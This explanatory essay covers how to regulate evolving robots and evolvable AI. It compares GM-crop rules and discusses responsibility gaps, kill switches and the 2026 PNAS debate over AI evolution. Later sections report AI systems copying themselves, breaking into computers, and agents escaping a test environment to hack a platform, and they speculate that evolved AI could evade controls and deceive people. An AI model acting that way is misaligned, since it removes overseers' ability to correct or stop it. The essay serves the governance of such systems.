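A control that works on one generation of evolving robots may fail on a later one, whereas a car factory can test a model once and then make thousands of identical cars. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots might adapt around any fixed safeguard. The robots don't have to plan this, because if a control catches some harmful robots and misses others, the ones it misses become the parents of the next generation.

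Robots might also evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes or pleasant sounds. People might then give them extra energy, allow them to reproduce or hesitate to use the kill switch, and some might come to see them as a form of life that deserves protection. This matters more if people select the parents. A human breeder could favour lovable robots for generations without noticing, whereas in ARE's 20-robot experiment a formula ranked the robots, so being lovable gave them no advantage. An overseer who sees only files and figures is less likely to grow fond of a robot, but watching robots is the best way to find out how they behave.

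Eiben and colleagues say that people must keep checking and adjusting the controls, as in an arms race between two species. Ofria's experience supports this, since he needed three versions of one test. He could apply each new version to his whole population, but a robot centre that improves its test can apply it only to robots that are still inside. Those already released will keep any behaviour the old test missed until somebody brings them back. That is a good reason to release robots in small batches and watch each batch for some time before building the next.

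## Rules and responsibility for artificial evolution

Hart asked for controls as strict as those on genetically modified crops, but didn't say which controls she meant. Britain has one set for contained use, which is work behind barriers such as the walls of a laboratory or greenhouse, and another for deliberate release, such as planting a trial field. For crops, the rules on release are much stricter, so the demands on a robot farm would depend mainly on whether the robots ever leave it.

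### What the GM rules require

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, oversees contained use. Anyone planning such work must first assess the risks and, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*, notify HSE of the premises. Work with micro-organisms falls into four classes. Class 1 projects carry no or negligible risk and need no separate notification. Laboratories must notify HSE of each project in classes 2 to 4, and they also need consent for classes 3 and 4.

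Crops grown indoors are regulated more lightly. They count as "larger GMOs", which have no risk classes. According to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*, the work needs notification only if the modification increases the risk to human health. *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* also require containment measures that match the risk assessment, an emergency plan if the assessment shows one is needed, and an immediate report of any accident. They define an accident as a significant, unintended release that endangers people or the environment.

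Planting a GM crop outdoors requires prior consent. The applicant must assess the environmental risks of that release, including cumulative long-term effects. For research releases in England, the environment secretary gives consent, according to the government's *Genetic Modification Inspectorate* page, while in Scotland the Scottish Government is responsible. Consent can carry conditions. In a recent consent, apparently for a medical trial, Defra, the environment department, told the holder to report any unforeseen harm within 72 hours of discovering it. The government's *Genetically modified organisms* describes a public register of every release consent.

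### A robot farm under the same rules

Hart has not proposed a robot version of these rules, but their division between containment and release could be applied to robots quite easily. A team would tell the regulator which building it was using, assess the risks of each experiment and report any robot that escaped and endangered someone. ARE's robots would presumably belong in the lowest class, since they are slow and run down unless a person recharges them. Hart's demand for controls as strict as those on GM crops is therefore more moderate than it sounds, because they would hardly affect the team at present.

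For larger organisms, HSE asks whether the modified one is more dangerous than the original. The same question would also be useful for robots, but the regulator should compare each robot with the founders of its family and not just with its parents. Otherwise danger could build up over many generations through increases that are each too small to notice.

Release would begin when robots went out to work. Sending them to the seabed or a rainforest, both of which Eiben and colleagues suggest as workplaces, would clearly need consent. A nuclear plant is a less clear case, because the robots would move from one sealed building to another, and a regulator might treat the plant as a second contained site. HSE tells people assessing GM work to consider whether an organism could establish itself in the environment or pass genes to other organisms. For robots, the equivalent questions are whether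 they could recharge themselves or pass controllers to machines already there.

Consent is harder to adapt. A GM developer may release only the organism described in its application, but a robot farm produces a different robot every time, and each one keeps learning. The regulator could examine every robot separately, which might be feasible at ten a week but not at a thousand. Or it could set limits on weight, speed and battery size and allow the release of any robot that stayed within them. This is more practical, but it protects people only if the regulator has anticipated which limits matter.

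### Seeds and files

The comparison with crops is weakest on how they spread. An escaped robot can't reproduce without a factory, and someone can retrieve it. Unlike many crops, it also has no wild relatives to breed with.

The robot's genotype, however, is a file. Anyone with a copy and a compatible fabricator can build the robot, or breed from it, in another country. Walls are the main way to contain a crop, but they don't stop a file from being copied. An inspector can destroy a field of GM maize but can't be sure of destroying every copy of a genotype.

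Controlling the hardware would therefore make more sense. A licence for each fabricator would be the nearest equivalent of HSE's register of premises, and it would be fairly easy to enforce while fabricators remain rare, bulky and unreliable. Tracking the parts would be harder, because anybody can buy a Raspberry Pi, the computer used in ARE's head organ.

### Machine law

No law in Britain or the European Union was written for robots that breed. The closest law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, which refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Makers of these machines will have to consider hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops, keep the machine within its defined task and space, and make sure people can always correct it. If a machine uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as stopping when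 somebody comes near, an independent body must assess that system before the machine goes on sale.

This wording fits robots that learn better than robots that breed. An ARE robot that went on sale while still adjusting its controller would probably count as self-evolving. Its offspring would be a new machine, and whoever put it on the market would have to assess it from scratch. The regulation would therefore apply to every evolved robot sold, but it would not limit how many robots a farm made or how far a family could change. The regulation also exempts some machines for nuclear installations, as well as machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably includes those in experiments like ARE's. Great Britain has separate machinery rules, based on an older EU directive.

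The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, may also apply to the file. It treats digital manufacturing files as products, so a person hurt by a printed object could claim against the supplier of a defective file. A court might have to decide whether an ARE genotype qualifies, because other software must first turn it into printing instructions. Either way, liability law compensates people after an injury, whereas Hart wants somebody to prevent it.

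### Who answers for an evolved robot

Suppose a robot bred to explore pushes through a barrier and injures a technician. One person chose the scoring rule, another wrote the mutation software and a third approved the file, but none of them designed the robot. Eiben and colleagues worry that cases like this leave a responsibility gap, in which a risk of harm exists but nobody is clearly answerable for it. The gap makes it hard to assign blame after an accident. It also makes accidents harder to prevent, because people neglect precautions when they don't know whose job they are.

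As a possible remedy, Eiben and colleagues turn to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must behave in line with human interests (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both how the process works and its moral and social significance (tracing). Such control can be indirect, so nobody has to steer each robot. Eiben and colleagues add that people should be able to monitor the process, as a customer follows a parcel.

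They think that a central facility, good predictions and a kill switch would do much to meet the tracking condition. They consider the tracing condition unmet because nobody yet understands or controls well enough how evolution unfolds in robots. They hope to gain that understanding by studying evolving robots. A team would therefore have to run the process for some time before anyone could properly take responsibility for it, which is awkward but tolerable as long as the robots stay small and indoors.

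Software can already provide a partial remedy by logging every genotype and the whole family tree. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find the generation in which a dangerous feature first appeared and the person who let it through. They might still not know why the feature was dangerous, because a robot's behaviour depends on its body, its controller, what it has learned and the floor it drives on, and the log covers only part of that.

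GM law assigns responsibility without requiring complete understanding. The 2014 Regulations give duties to "a person responsible for the contained use" before the work starts, and the same person has to report accidents. A law on robot farms could name the operator in the same way. The injured technician would know whom to hold to account, even if the operator understood the robot no better than anyone else. That would close most of the legal gap, but the tracing condition would still be unmet. Eiben and colleagues don't settle how far the designers of an evolutionary system are responsible for what it produces several generations later, but naming an operator would make that question less urgent.

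### Whether the robots deserve protection

Eiben and colleagues also ask whether people might owe something to the robots. They suggest people might come to think so because the robots would reproduce, which the group considers the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology, and because the robots would be products of evolution and not only of human design. People might then feel obligations towards them like those they feel towards whales or dogs, and might wonder whether pressing the kill switch means turning off a machine or killing a living thing.

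Neither reason is strong on its own. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, yet nobody hesitates to take antibiotics. People protect dogs and whales largely because they can suffer, and nothing suggests that a Raspberry Pi running a motor controller can. Eiben and colleagues are careful to write mostly about what people may come to feel, and their argument is quite plausible as a prediction about feelings.

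The kind of kill switch Hart recommends would not kill any robots, even if they were alive, because the existing ones would keep running. Someone who objected to using it would have to argue that the population has a claim to continue, as people sometimes say of an endangered species. Eiben and colleagues seem to have seen this, since they draw attention to the population as well as to individual robots. But a population's claim to continue is harder to defend than a claim against killing, and an overseer could meet part of it by keeping the genotypes on file, so that extinction need not be permanent.

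### The 2026 dispute over AI that evolves

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry made a similar argument about software in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their paper is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment, and human control erodes.

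Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program from more than 30 years ago in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time without a scoring rule. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites soon evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts became resistant, and then parasites of the parasites appeared.

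Breeding would be safer, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't think it is safe. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Like Eiben and colleagues, the three also expect evolution to evade any imperfect control, as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. So they want reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete", in the words of *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

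The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had written about AI and natural selection with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is. He replied in Quillette in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later published a shorter version. He argues that AI is domesticated, since companies, customers and regulators all favour obedient systems and even the most advanced experiments leave selection to people. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

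Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that nobody is in charge of breeding freely available models, because thousands of users copy and modify them. Boudry answers that thousands of people also bred dogs without any central plan, and the dogs stayed domesticated. He adds that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The dog example is good, but the chess example is weaker because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands on other computers.

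Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They write that as AI systems grow more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think they could make an ecosystem possible.

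Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders judged dogs by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. But a rare fault in a dog affects only that dog, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. Readers commenting on his essay raise another problem for his argument, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had trained and selected those agents, so the incident shows that domestication is less of a guarantee than Boudry suggests. It doesn't show that AI has begun to evolve in the wild, because nothing in it involved inheritance over generations.

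The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, and he expects some to get loose eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear the collapse of human society.

### Robots and software compared

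Hart is not an author of any of these papers, but her safeguards resemble those that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose. The three researchers would require human approval before an AI system is deployed or installs itself on a new computer, and Hart's overseer would have much the same role. They would also treat model variants as a form of genetic material and review their origins, much as Eiben and colleagues would log family trees.

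By their definition, ARE is a breeder scenario because people wrote the scoring rule and ran the fabricator. Their warning about breeding still applies in a small way, because ARE scored its robots on how much of an arena they explored. Unlike breeding animals for milk, selecting robots for exploration favors those that are good at getting past barriers, which also makes them good at getting out of a pen.

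The main difference is how good the control has to be. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask for "absolute and complete" control, a standard that no regulator meets for anything. Their demand is understandable, since software can copy itself quickly and with few resources, and each copy is another chance to find a gap. An imperfect control might hold for years with robots that are slow to print, but that advantage disappears if a team tests safety in simulation and breeds from the designs that pass.

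GM crops also come up in this dispute as an example of what to avoid. In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, by which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames the ban on Golden Rice, a GM rice meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. That figure depends on how many people would have eaten the rice, but his general point is a reason not to copy the GM rules without thought. Strict rules on robot breeding could delay machines that would spare people dangerous work in old nuclear plants. The harm from delay is small while no such machine is ready, and the graded classes for contained use would keep it small for low-risk research.

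Graded rules need a way to tell when a project has moved up a grade. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that present AI governance lacks one. Existing frameworks focus on things such as intended use, capability and human oversight, which don't show when a single system has become a population that can evolve. Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties. Their list is meant for AI agents, but it also works for ARE's 20-robot experiment.

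| Property to check | ARE's 20-robot experiment |
|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | No, people loaded parts and dealt with faults |
| Passes on lasting information | Yes, through genotypes |
| Produces variation | Yes, software mutated the genotypes |
| Undergoes selection | Yes, a formula ranked the parents |
| Can act on the outside world | Barely, in an arena two metres across |

Three of the five items on this list were present, and the field is working towards the other two, a fabricator that runs unattended and robots that leave the laboratory. A regulator using the list would watch for these two and could tighten the rules when either appeared.

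Rana and Singh also want developers to digitally sign each variant of an agent and be able to revoke it. A fabricator could likewise refuse any genotype without the overseer's signature, which would block many of the copied files. This would not stop somebody who built a fabricator from published plans and left out the check. Finally, they propose testing shutdown in advance, under conditions the system is not used to. Operators of a robot farm could easily do this by pressing the kill switch halfway through a print, or with the network down, and seeing whether the next robot still came out.
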